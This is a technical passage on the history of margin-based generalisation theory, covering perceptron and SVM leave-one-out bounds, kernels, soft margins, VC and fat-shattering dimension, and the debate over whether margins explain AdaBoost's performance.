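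The leave-one-out argument also has a version based on the margin. Let w be the solution on all n + 1 examples, with weights α, and let w′ be the solution without example i, with weights α′. Suppose w′ misclassifies example i, so w′·zᵢ ≤ 0. Then example i must be a support vector, with w·zᵢ = 1, and removing it lowers its score by s = w·zᵢ − w′·zᵢ, which is at least 1.

The first step is to show that

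‖w − w′‖² ≤ αᵢs.

The vector w − w′ is αᵢzᵢ plus a term (αⱼ − α′ⱼ)zⱼ for every other example j. Taking the scalar product of each term with w − w′ and adding the results gives ‖w − w′‖². The term for example i contributes αᵢs. The term for example j contributes

αⱼ(w·zⱼ − w′·zⱼ) − α′ⱼ(w·zⱼ − w′·zⱼ).

If αⱼ is positive, w·zⱼ is exactly 1 and w′·zⱼ is at least 1, so the first part is at most zero. If α′ⱼ is positive, w′·zⱼ is exactly 1 and w·zⱼ is at least 1, so the second part, which is subtracted, is at least zero. The other examples therefore contribute at most zero to the total.

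The second step compares s with the distance between the two solutions. Since s = (w − w′)·zᵢ and zᵢ is no longer than R, s is at most R‖w − w′‖. Squaring this and using the first step gives s² ≤ R²αᵢs, and hence s ≤ R²αᵢ. Since s is at least 1,

αᵢ ≥ 1/R².

Every leave-one-out error therefore uses up at least 1/R² of the total weight. The total is 1/γ², so there can be at most R²/γ² errors. Averaging over random samples gives

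expected error ≤ (expected value of R²/γ²) / (n + 1).

Chapelle and Vapnik credit Tommi Jaakkola and David Haussler with the inequality that links the change in score to αᵢ for classifiers without a threshold. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* gives the longer proof for classifiers with a threshold, which compares the optimal values of the two optimisation problems.

In the two-point data set, each example is misclassified when it is left out. Without (2, 1), the solution is (−1/2, 1/2), which gives the missing example a score of −1/2. Without (−1, 1), the solution is (2/5, 1/5), which gives a score of −1/5. The weights of 1/3 and 2/3 are both above 1/R² = 1/5, as the proof requires. The bound of five errors is uninformative here because there are only two examples. With 10,000 examples and R/γ = 10, the bound is 100 errors, or 1%, in any number of dimensions.

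The limit R²/γ² can be much lower than the number of support vectors. In *From Margin To Sparsity*, Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson give an example where the two classes lie on parallel lines √2 apart, inside a ball of radius 1. Every training example then lies exactly at the margin and may be a support vector, so counting support vectors gives no useful bound. But R²/γ² is 2, so at most two examples can cause errors.

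### The same rate for two learners

Both arguments give an expected error of at most R²/γ² divided by n + 1. The maximum-margin classifier reaches the margin γ, while the perceptron usually ends with a smaller one, as its run on the two points showed. The perceptron's bound still holds because it requires only that a separator with margin γ exists, not that the perceptron finds it.

The same bound on the expected error holds if the perceptron, instead of stopping at a random point, cycles through its training set until it makes no more mistakes. Freund and Schapire quote a theorem from the 1974 book for this case. Removing an example on which the perceptron never makes a mistake leaves the whole run unchanged, so only the examples that caused corrections can produce leave-one-out errors. There are at most R²/γ² of these, which gives the bound.

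These bounds are averages over possible training sets, so an unlucky training set could produce a much worse classifier. Graepel and colleagues derived a guarantee that holds with high probability. The perceptron's final weights depend only on the examples that caused corrections. If there are few of these, the many remaining examples act as a test set that the final classifier classifies correctly. They concluded that whenever a large observed margin justifies using a support vector machine, every solution the perceptron finds on the same data also has a small guaranteed error.

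Their results on 60,000 images of handwritten digits fit this conclusion. Each task was to tell one digit from the other nine, using products of up to four pixels as features. The perceptron's error ranged from 0.2% to 0.7% and the support vector machine's from 0.1% to 0.6%. The two differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on any digit, though the support vector machine had lower error on five digits and higher on only one. Maximising the margin may therefore have helped slightly, but the bounds could not have predicted this, because they were lower for the perceptron on every digit. Even these lower bounds were 18 to 34 times the measured error.

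The two learners' guarantees differ when the gap between the classes is narrow. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a disc and a line through its centre determines the labels. As n grows, some examples fall closer to the line, and the margin typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n. R²/γ² then grows like n², so dividing it by n + 1 gives no useful bound for either learner, but the maximum-margin classifier still has Chervonenkis's first bound, which is 2/(n + 1) in two dimensions.

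## Support vector machines and capacity measured by the margin, 1992 to 1998

In the mid-1960s, the two rival laboratories in Moscow each had one of the two ideas behind the support vector machine. Aizerman's group could make a linear learner non-linear by changing how it calculates scalar products. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the maximum-margin hyperplane, which can be computed from scalar products alone. According to Vapnik, nobody combined the two ideas until Boser, Guyon and Vapnik did so in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (1992).

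### Kernels

Some data sets that no hyperplane separates become separable once products of the coordinates serve as extra coordinates. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label +1, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label −1. No line separates these classes. But if each input x = (x₁, x₂) is replaced by

φ(x) = (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²),

the middle coordinate is √2 for the positive inputs and −√2 for the negative ones, so a plane separates them. The space that contains the new vectors is the feature space.

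The difficulty is the number of products. An image of 256 pixels has about 33,000 products of up to two pixels and nearly ten billion of up to five. A kernel makes it unnecessary to calculate them. It is a function K(x, x′) that gives the scalar product of φ(x) and φ(x′) directly from the original inputs. In the example,

φ(x)·φ(x′) = x₁²x′₁² + 2x₁x₂x′₁x′₂ + x₂²x′₂² = (x·x′)².

In the same way, the kernel (x·x′ + 1)^q covers all products of up to q coordinates. Computing it takes one scalar product of the original inputs and one power, however large q is.

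The maximum-margin w is a weighted sum of the support vectors, so the score of a new input x is the sum of the terms αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x). To find the weights αᵢ, Boser and colleagues maximised

(α₁ + … + αₙ) − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where no αᵢ may be negative. If the classifier also has a free threshold b, the terms αᵢyᵢ must add up to zero. This problem has one unknown per training example, whatever the dimension of the feature space. For the four points above, every weight is 1/8 and the score simplifies to x₁x₂. The margin in the feature space is √2 and the radius is 2, so R²/γ² is 2.

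A function of two inputs is a kernel only if it is the scalar product in some feature space. By Mercer's theorem, a symmetric function K(u, v) meets this requirement if the double integral of K(u, v)g(u)g(v) is nonnegative for every function g whose square has a finite integral. The Gaussian kernel, e^(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), satisfies Mercer's condition, and its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. A hyperplane in that space can fit any labelling of any finite set of distinct inputs.

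### Room for mistakes

The hard-margin problem requires a score of at least 1 on every signed example, so one mislabelled or illegible image near the boundary can change the whole solution. Boser and colleagues noticed that such images tend to have the largest weights αᵢ. After they removed meaningless and ambiguous images from a postal database, a linear classifier made fewer errors on the test set.

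Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, instead allowed any example to fall short of the required score at a price. The shortfall of example i is its slack, ξᵢ, which is never negative. In the form that is now standard, the soft-margin problem is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every example. An example with slack between 0 and 1 is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, and one with slack above 1 is on the wrong side. Cortes and Vapnik would have liked to minimise the number of errors, but that problem is NP-complete. In their experiments they penalised the square of the total slack, not the total itself.

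The constant C sets how heavily a shortfall is penalised. If the data are separable and C is large enough, the solution is the hard-margin one. A smaller C gives a shorter w, and so a wider margin, but allows more shortfalls. In the maximisation over α, the only change is that no αᵢ may exceed C, which limits the influence of any single example.

On the two-point data set, without a threshold, the hard-margin weights on the two examples are 1/3 and 2/3, so C has no effect when it is at least 2/3. At C = 0.5 the solution is w = (0.1, 0.8). The signed example (2, 1) still scores 1, but (−1, 1) scores only 0.7. The distance from the boundary at which the score reaches 1 grows from 1 to 1.24, and the second example is closer than that, at 0.87. At C = 0.1 both example weights equal C, and w points along (1, 2), the sum of the signed examples.

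For a given w, the smallest slack that an example with score u can have is the larger of 1 − u and zero. This quantity is the hinge loss, which Vapnik presents as a piecewise linear approximation to the logistic loss. The logistic loss never reaches zero, but the hinge loss is zero once u reaches 1. Examples with scores above 1 have no effect on the solution, and w has a finite length.

### Handwritten digits

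Cortes and Vapnik tested the method on digits from US postal codes, with 7,300 training images and 2,000 test images of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained ten classifiers, each separating one digit from the other nine, and assigned each test image to the digit whose classifier gave the highest score.

| Degree of the products | Test error | Support vectors per classifier | Dimensions of the feature space |
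| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.0% | 200 | 256 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | about 33,000 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 148 | about 10⁶ |
| 4 | 4.3% | 165 | about 10⁹ |
| 5 | 4.3% | 175 | about 10¹² |
| 6 | 4.2% | 185 | about 10¹⁴ |
| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | about 10¹⁶ |

The dimensions are Cortes and Vapnik's estimates, and the largest are too high. Counting each distinct product once gives about 1.6 × 10¹³ dimensions for degree 7, or two billion per training image. Even so, the error hardly changes from degree 3 to degree 7, and the number of support vectors rises by less than a third. The linear classifiers have more support vectors than the higher-degree ones because no hyperplane separates the original images. Each linear classifier misclassifies 34 training images on average, whereas the ten degree-2 classifiers misclassify four in total.

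On the same test, the error rate was 2.5% for people, 16% to 17% for decision trees, 6.6% for the best two-layer neural network, and 5.1% for LeNet 1, a five-layer network designed for digits. In later experiments, Vapnik reported error rates of 4.0% for a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, 4.1% for one with a Gaussian kernel, and 4.2% for one with a kernel modelled on a neural network. Any two of these three machines shared more than 80% of their support vectors.

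On a larger set from the US standards institute NIST, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, a degree-4 support vector machine had a 1.1% error rate, the same as LeNet 4, a network that engineers had designed for this data set. The benchmark team pointed out that the support vector machine would have done equally well if every image's pixels had been shuffled in the same way. Such shuffling leaves the scalar products between images unchanged, so the machine used no information about which pixels are neighbours.

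The individual NIST classifiers had between 989 and 2,765 support vectors. Dividing these counts by the 60,000 training examples gives leave-one-out estimates of 1.6% to 4.6%, six to twelve times the measured errors.

The digit results show that the number of weights is not a reliable guide to error on new data. They do not show that maximising the margin caused the low error, because Cortes and Vapnik did not compare the maximum-margin hyperplane with other separators in the same feature space. In the later comparison by Graepel and colleagues, the perceptron did almost as well.

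### Counting labellings with a margin

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can give them every possible labelling. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but there is no set of four points for which they can produce all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions, the VC dimension of hyperplanes is d + 1 with a free threshold and d if they must pass through the origin.

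The uniform bounds that began with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1968 paper depend on this number. If a class has VC dimension h, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in it satisfies

error ≤ training error + √( c(h ln(n/h) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where c is a constant. This bound is informative only when n is much larger than h, whereas in the degree-7 experiment h is about two billion times n.

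In a 1998 tutorial on support vector machines, Burges showed that Gaussian kernels can have infinite VC dimension. If the inputs are very far apart compared with σ, the kernel is almost 0 for any two different inputs and exactly 1 for each input with itself. The n vectors in the feature space are then almost perpendicular, and a hyperplane can give them any labels. Burges called the good performance of machines with these kernels a "striking conundrum". The margin reflects this ability to fit any labels. For n perpendicular unit vectors, the largest margin is 1/√n, so R²/γ² equals n and the margin-based bounds give no useful guarantee either.

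Vapnik had already proposed a measure of capacity that takes the margin into account. He considered points inside a ball of radius R and only those hyperplanes that stay at a distance of at least γ from all of them. His theorem is that such hyperplanes can shatter at most

min(R²/γ², d) + 1

of the points, where R²/γ² is rounded up to a whole number. With R/γ = 10, the limit is 101 points, even in 10¹³ dimensions.

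Vapnik's bound was usually quoted with R²/γ² rounded down, which Burges noticed is wrong. A counterexample is an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle of radius 1. A line can separate any corner from the other two with a margin of 0.75, so all three points can be shattered. But R²/γ² is 1.78, and rounding that down and adding one, as the bound does, would allow only two points. Earlier proofs also assumed that the best arrangement of points is a regular simplex, the equivalent of an equilateral triangle in more dimensions. Hush and Scovel proved that assumption in *On the VC Dimension of Bounded Margin Classifiers* (2001).

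Vapnik chose the degree of the polynomial for each postal digit by estimating capacity as R²/γ², without looking at the test data. The estimates for the chosen classifiers ranged from 101 to 1,445, in feature spaces that he estimated to have 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ dimensions. Among degrees 2 to 7, the chosen degree had the fewest test errors, or tied for the fewest, on five digits. On the other five, it made at most three more errors than the best degree, out of 2,000 test images.

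Burges ran a similar test on the width σ of a Gaussian kernel, training on 10,000 NIST images. The VC bound calculated from the margin was about 100 times the measured error. Yet in the example he plotted, the bound and the error were lowest at the same width, and for the digits 2 to 9 the values of σ² that minimised them differed by at most a factor of two. The bound from counting support vectors was closer to the true error, but it had no minimum in the range he tested and so could not be used to choose σ. These experiments support using R²/γ² to compare classifiers, but not to estimate their error.

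### A class chosen after seeing the data

Vapnik justified large margins by a principle he called structural risk minimisation. Before seeing any data, the designer arranges the classifiers in nested classes of increasing VC dimension. The learner then picks the class and classifier that minimise the training error plus the capacity term. Because the classes are fixed in advance, the uniform bound holds for each of them.

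Whether a hyperplane has margin γ depends on where the training inputs fall, so the class of hyperplanes with margin γ is not defined until the data arrive. Vapnik acknowledged this as "one violation of the SRM principle", which requires classes to be fixed before the data are seen. If the class instead contains every hyperplane the learner might have chosen, its VC dimension is again d or d + 1.

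Another problem is that Vapnik's theorem counts labellings only of points at least γ from the hyperplane, and many new inputs may be closer than that even when no training input is. Burges examined what happens if the classifier treats points in this strip around the hyperplane separately. If every point in the strip gets the same label, or if every such point counts as an error, the VC dimension can exceed Vapnik's limit. If every such point counts as correct, the limit holds, but the classifier is no longer a support vector machine.

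Vapnik's own solution was to define the margin on the training and test inputs together. This satisfies his principle but changes the problem, because the learner needs the unlabelled test inputs before it chooses a hyperplane.

### Shattering with room to spare

Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, proved a bound for the original problem that allows the choice of class to depend on the data. They worked with the scores w·x instead of the labels. The functions that map x to w·x, with w of length 1, form a class fixed in advance. The margin only determines how precisely the analysis has to distinguish these functions.

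The measure of capacity at a given precision is the fat-shattering dimension. A class of real-valued functions γ-shatters the points x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds r₁, …, rₘ with the following property. For every choice of signs b₁, …, bₘ, some function f in the class satisfies

bᵢ(f(xᵢ) − rᵢ) ≥ γ for every i.

f must exceed the threshold by at least γ where the sign is +1 and be below it by at least γ where the sign is −1. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

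For linear functions with w of length 1 and inputs no longer than R, this dimension is at most R²/γ². Hush and Scovel credit the method of proof to Leonid Gurvits, and to Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor. The simplest case has all thresholds at zero. For every choice of signs there is then a w of length 1 with bᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for each of the m points. Adding these inequalities gives

w·(b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ) ≥ mγ.

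Since w has length 1, the signed sum must have length at least mγ, and this is true for every choice of signs.

Now choose the signs by tossing coins. The squared length of the signed sum consists of the terms ‖xᵢ‖² and the cross terms bᵢbⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). Each cross term is zero on average, because bᵢbⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average squared length is therefore the sum of the ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most mR². At least one choice of signs gives a length no greater than the root of this average, so

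mγ ≤ R√m, and hence m ≤ R²/γ².

The thresholds don't affect the result, because they cancel when the inequalities for a choice of signs are added to those for the opposite choice. The difference between the two weight vectors then has an inner product of at least 2mγ with the signed sum. Each weight vector has length 1, so their difference has length at most 2, and the signed sum again has length at least mγ.

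The inequality mγ ≤ R√m is also central to the modern proof of Novikoff's theorem, where m counts corrections instead of points. In that proof the cross terms are never positive because the perceptron adds only examples it got wrong, while here they average to zero because the signs are random.

Novikoff's theorem implies the zero-threshold result directly. If the adversary from the lower bound for online learners shows the m points to a perceptron, the perceptron makes m mistakes. Because the points are γ-shattered, some w separates them with margin γ whatever labels the adversary chooses, so m is at most R²/γ². The adversary's perpendicular inputs show that this bound can be reached.

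### From scores to error rates

A version of Chervonenkis's two-sample argument turns the bound on the fat-shattering dimension into a generalisation guarantee. The steps below assume a fixed γ and data that some w separates with margin γ.

1. Suppose w has margin at least γ on all n training examples but an error rate above ε. On a second sample of n examples, it will probably make at least εn/2 mistakes.
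2. Replace w by a function g whose scores differ from those of w by less than γ/2 on all 2n inputs. On the training examples, the signed score of g is still above γ/2, and on the mistakes in the second sample it is below γ/2. The function g therefore still distinguishes the two groups.
3. A finite list of such functions is enough for every possible w. The logarithm of the length of this list is at most about R²/γ² times the square of ln n.
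4. Pair each training example with one from the second sample and swap each pair according to a coin toss. For any one g, the probability that all of its scores below γ/2 end up in the second sample is at most 2^(−εn/2). Multiplying by the length of the list limits the probability for every w at once.

Repeating the argument for γ = R/2, R/4, R/8 and so on, with failure probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, removes the need to fix γ in advance. The probabilities add up to at most δ, and any margin found in the data is within a factor of two of one on the list. The learner can therefore measure the margin on the training set and still have a valid guarantee.

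Larsen and Schalburg quote the form that Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor published in 1999. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w that separates the training set with margin γ satisfies

error ≤ c( R² ln²n / (γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ),

where c is a constant. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor also covered data with some shortfalls. The bound is then the margin loss, which is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most γ, plus a constant times the square root of the expression in brackets. This gives the soft margin a justification of its own. It can be worth accepting a few shortfalls in exchange for a larger γ.

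Like the leave-one-out bound, the bound for separable data contains R²/γ² divided by n, but its additional logarithm and constant make it much weaker in practice. With R/γ = 10 and 10,000 examples, its first term is 85% even if c is 1, while the leave-one-out bound on the average error is 1%. According to *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002), the constants in the 1998 bounds were either about 1,000 or not stated. Burges, writing when these results were new, concluded that structural risk minimisation still did not rigorously explain why support vector machines generalise well.

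### Small weights in neural networks

Fat shattering applies to any real-valued functions, and Bartlett (1998) applied it to neural networks in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*. Bounds based on VC dimension required at least as many training examples as weights, but networks often did well with far fewer. The conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, contains the main results and sketches of the proofs.

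Each unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a smooth, bounded function. Bartlett limited the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering any unit to A, and the size of each input coordinate to B. For a two-layer network with d inputs, the fat-shattering dimension is then at most of the order of

B²A⁶ ln d / γ⁴,

apart from further logarithmic factors. Here γ is a margin in the network's output, not a distance between inputs. The number of hidden units does not appear. Without a limit on the weights, networks with arbitrarily many hidden units have infinite VC dimension.

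The number of units drops out because of an approximation result that Andrew Barron attributes to Bernard Maurey. An average of any number of bounded functions can be approximated by an average of k of them, with squared error of order 1/k. If the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most A, then on the order of A²/γ² hidden units are enough to reproduce the output to within γ on average. Adding more units without increasing A therefore adds little capacity at that scale.

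Bartlett's error bound is the fraction of training examples with an output margin below γ, plus a term that depends on the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. Networks at the time usually learned by minimising the squared difference between their output and the label, which tends to give most examples a large margin. If the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can be misclassified or have an output smaller than 0.5 in size. Bartlett concluded that the theory supports the common techniques of weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the weights grow large.

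The bound is far too loose to predict error rates. For a linear classifier with R/γ = 10, its additional term falls to 10 percentage points only after nearly four billion examples. The bound also loosens quickly with depth, because in a network with L layers the limit A is raised to the power L(L + 1). Doubling A multiplies the bound on the dimension by 64 for two layers and by about a billion for five.

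## Boosting as a test of the margin explanation, from 1996

The margin bounds of the 1990s were too loose to predict error rates, so the case for the margin depended on whether it tracked the error in experiments. Boosting, which builds a weighted vote among many simple classifiers, gave researchers an unusual chance to check. The vote often keeps improving on new data long after it has stopped making errors on the training data. The margin might explain this late improvement, which the training error can't because it is already zero.

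### AdaBoost and the margin of a vote

In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learner that only slightly beats random guessing could be used to build one that is almost always right. Robert Schapire proved that it could. Freund and Schapire then developed AdaBoost, a practical algorithm that needs no advance knowledge of how accurate the weak learner is. It works as follows:

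1. Give each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n.
2. Pass the weighted examples to the base learner, which returns a classifier h with outputs +1 and −1. Let ε be the total weight of the examples that h gets wrong.
3. Give h the coefficient α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) in the vote.
4. Multiply the weight of each example that h got wrong by e^α and every other weight by e^(−α), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
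5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. The final classifier predicts the sign of α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x).

If ε is 0.2, for example, step 4 doubles the weights of the misclassified examples and halves the others. Each group then has a total weight of 0.4 before rescaling, so h is wrong on half of the new weight. The split is even for every ε, so the base learner can't do well by returning h again.

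The margin of an example under a vote is

y(α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x)) / (α₁ + … + α_T).

In boosting, an example's margin is the share of the weighted vote for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one, so it lies between −1 and 1. The vote is a linear classifier whose inputs are the outputs of the base classifiers. Its margin is divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights, whereas the margin in the earlier sections is divided by their Euclidean length.

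AdaBoost can raise this margin after the training error has reached zero. Suppose there are three examples and three base classifiers, A, B and C, each wrong on a different example. If the base learner always returns the classifier with the lowest weighted error, the first six rounds are as follows.

| Round | Classifier | Weighted error | Coefficient | Smallest margin of the vote so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
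| 1 | A | 0.333 | 0.35 | −1 |
| 2 | B | 0.250 | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| 3 | C | 0.167 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 4 | A | 0.200 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 5 | B | 0.188 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | C | 0.192 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

From round 3 the vote is right on all three examples, but the smallest margin keeps growing towards 1/3. No vote can do better, because one of the classifiers always has at least a third of the total voting weight, and the example it gets wrong has a margin of at most 1/3. The example weights settle into a repeating cycle here, though *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) gives a case in which they never approach a cycle.

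The choice of norm matters when there are many base classifiers. In the earlier example with 100 features of +1 or −1, where the label is the first feature, R/γ can be as large as 10. The ℓ1 margin is 1, its highest possible value, and stays at 1 however many irrelevant features are added.

### The letter experiment

Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, applied AdaBoost to decision trees on a benchmark for recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. Five trees voting together made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, the test error was 3.1%, although the trees had more than two million nodes in total. An earlier bound by Freund and Schapire grew with the number of boosting rounds and predicted that the test error would eventually rise.

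The margins did change after round 5. With more than two labels, the margin is the correct label's share of the vote minus the largest share won by any wrong label. At round 5, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and by round 100 none did.

Schapire and colleagues compared this with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote. Bagging 1,000 trees gave a test error of 6.6%. Up to half of the examples had a margin of 1, which boosting never reached, but more examples had margins near zero than with boosting. This suggests that the low end of the margin distribution matters more than the high end. But the evidence is limited because each curve came from a single run, and the number of trees rose with the margins.

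Leo Breiman favoured a rival explanation, that voting averages out the random variation between trees trained on different samples. This fits bagging well, but boosting also helped stumps, which are single-test trees that vary little between samples. On one artificial data set, boosting cut the error of stumps from 40.6% to 12.2%, while the estimated variance rose.

### Replacing the vote with a small sample

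Schapire and colleagues supported the margin explanation with a bound. Let H be a finite set of base classifiers, and let the margin loss at θ be the fraction of training examples with a vote margin of at most θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote over H satisfies, for every θ above 0,

error ≤ margin loss at θ + c√( ln n ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n ),

where |H| is the number of classifiers in H and c is a constant. The number of rounds does not appear.

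The proof replaces the full vote f, with its coefficients scaled to add up to 1, by a small random one:

1. Treat the coefficients as probabilities, draw N base classifiers at random and give them equal votes. Call the result g.
2. For any input, g(x) is the average of N independent values of +1 or −1 whose expected value is f(x). The probability that g(x) is more than θ/2 above f(x) is at most e^(−Nθ²/8), and the same limit applies below. If f is wrong on an example, g therefore rarely has a margin above θ/2 there. If f has a margin above θ, g rarely has one of θ/2 or less.
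3. There are at most |H|^N possible votes g. For all of them at once, the fraction of training examples with margins of at most θ/2 is within about √(N ln|H| / 2n) of the corresponding probability on new data.
4. Combining these facts, the error of f exceeds its margin loss by at most about 2e^(−Nθ²/8) + √(N ln|H| / 2n).

With a larger N, g approximates f more closely, but there are more possible votes. The proof takes N to be about (4/θ²) ln(n/ln|H|). With a million base classifiers, 10,000 examples and θ = 0.5, that is 106 voters, whether the full vote has 200 members or 200,000. A vote with large margins can therefore be approximated by a vote of relatively few classifiers.

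With δ = 0.01, the bound in this case adds 35 percentage points to the margin loss, or 12 points with 100,000 training examples. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds were far too pessimistic to predict error rates and could only explain the shape of the curves.

They also described a case in which voting overfits and the overfitting shows in the margin. For each of n training examples, take one classifier that gives the correct label there and the opposite label everywhere else, and a second that always predicts that example's label. Together, the 2n classifiers get every training example right, but with a margin of only 1/n, and their vote is tied on any new input. The case shows that averaging extremely simple classifiers does not guarantee a simple result.

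AdaBoost avoids tiny margins if its base classifiers are accurate enough. The edge of a base classifier is the weight of the examples it gets right minus the weight of those it gets wrong, or 1 − 2ε. If every edge is at least r, Schapire and colleagues showed that the margin loss at θ after T rounds is at most

[ (1 − r)^(1−θ) (1 + r)^(1+θ) ]^(T/2).

For θ up to r/2, the expression in brackets is below 1, so the limit shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If each base classifier has a weighted error of 30%, r is 0.4. At most 1.1% of the examples then have a margin of 0.1 or less after 100 rounds, and at most 0.013% after 200 rounds. In a training set of 5,000, 0.013% is less than one example, so no example has a margin that small after 200 rounds.

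### Breiman's objection

If large margins explain AdaBoost's success, an algorithm that makes them larger should do better. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested this with an algorithm called arc-gv. It differs from AdaBoost only in the coefficient, which is

½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

where r is the edge of the new base classifier and ρ is the smallest margin of the vote so far. The first term is AdaBoost's coefficient. The second means that a classifier gets a positive coefficient only if its edge exceeds the smallest margin.

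Breiman analysed the problem as a game in which one player chooses weights for the examples and the other chooses a vote. By the minimax theorem, the largest minimum margin that any vote can reach equals the smallest value that the largest edge can take as the example weights vary. In the case with three classifiers, weighting the examples equally gives each classifier an edge of 1/3, which is also the largest possible minimum margin. Arc-gv's minimum margin converges to the largest possible value if the base learner always finds the classifier with the largest edge.

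Breiman also proved a new bound for votes whose smallest margin is θ. Up to constants, it is

ln n ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(|H|/δ)/n,

without the square root in the 1998 bound, so it falls much faster as n grows. It depends on the training margins only through the smallest one, which arc-gv maximises. Yet in Breiman's experiments, arc-gv had higher margins than AdaBoost and a higher test error on almost every data set. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

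### Deeper trees and lower average margins

In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment. Like Breiman, they used trees with exactly 16 leaves to keep the complexity of the base classifiers constant. They ran both algorithms for 500 rounds on ten random splits of five data sets. Each table cell gives the average for AdaBoost first and arc-gv second.

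| Data set | Test error | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% / 3.04% | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% / 7.69% | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% / 1.76% | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% / 2.38% | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18% / 3.45% | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

The results confirmed Breiman's finding, but they also showed that arc-gv's trees were deeper. Allowing deep trees permits far more shapes with 16 leaves, so arc-gv was in effect choosing from a larger set H, which weakens the bound. Its individual trees also overfitted slightly more. On the breast cancer data, for example, the average gap between a tree's test and training error was 4.1 percentage points for arc-gv and 3.5 for AdaBoost.

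Depth is a less convincing explanation for the digits 1 and 7. On that data the trees had almost the same depth, and their gaps were 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's.

In a second experiment, Reyzin and Schapire used stumps, which all have the same complexity, and averaged the results of 100 runs of 100 rounds. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but its average margin was much lower on all five, at 0.05 to 0.14 compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for AdaBoost. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four data sets, though by at most 0.7 percentage points. On three data sets the minimum margins were still negative on average, so this experiment provides little evidence about what happens after the training error reaches zero.

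The 1998 bound holds for every θ, so it depends on the whole distribution of margins. Arc-gv's results do not contradict it, because arc-gv had either more complex trees or lower margins overall. A cleaner test would use a base learner of fixed complexity with which arc-gv gets higher margins throughout the distribution. Reyzin and Schapire found no such learner and left the question open. In later experiments, other researchers improved the margin distribution of a vote at fixed complexity without lowering its test error, which is evidence against the margin as a full explanation.

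### Bounds that use the whole distribution

Breiman's bound was still sharper than the 1998 one, which seemed to favour the smallest margin. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, removed this discrepancy with a bound that is at least as good as both. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

error ≤ M + √(MA) + A, where A = ln n ln|H| / (θ²n)

and M is the margin loss at θ. When M is zero, only A remains, as in Breiman's bound. When M is large, the square root dominates, as in the 1998 bound.

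Their full formula shows how little the smallest margin may matter. With a million examples, a million base classifiers and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error is 37% if every example has a margin of exactly 0.1. The bound is only 4% if 99% of the examples have margins of at least 0.5 and the rest have margins barely above zero, even though the smallest margin is then much lower.

Gao and Zhou called their result a complete answer to Breiman's doubt. Their sharper upper bound on the error answers his theoretical argument, but it does not show that the margin distribution caused AdaBoost's lower error. They also noted that the average margin alone does not determine the error rate, and gave an example of three voting classifiers with the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0.

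Work since 2019 has established how tight such bounds can be, starting with *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019), which constructed data on which votes with large margins still have high error. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, then lowered the upper bound by replacing ln n in the square root with ln(e/M), which is much smaller when a sizeable share of the examples have small margins. Except when n is astronomically large compared with |H|, their bound matches the best lower bound up to a constant factor, so no bound that uses only n, |H|, δ, θ and M can improve on it by more than that.

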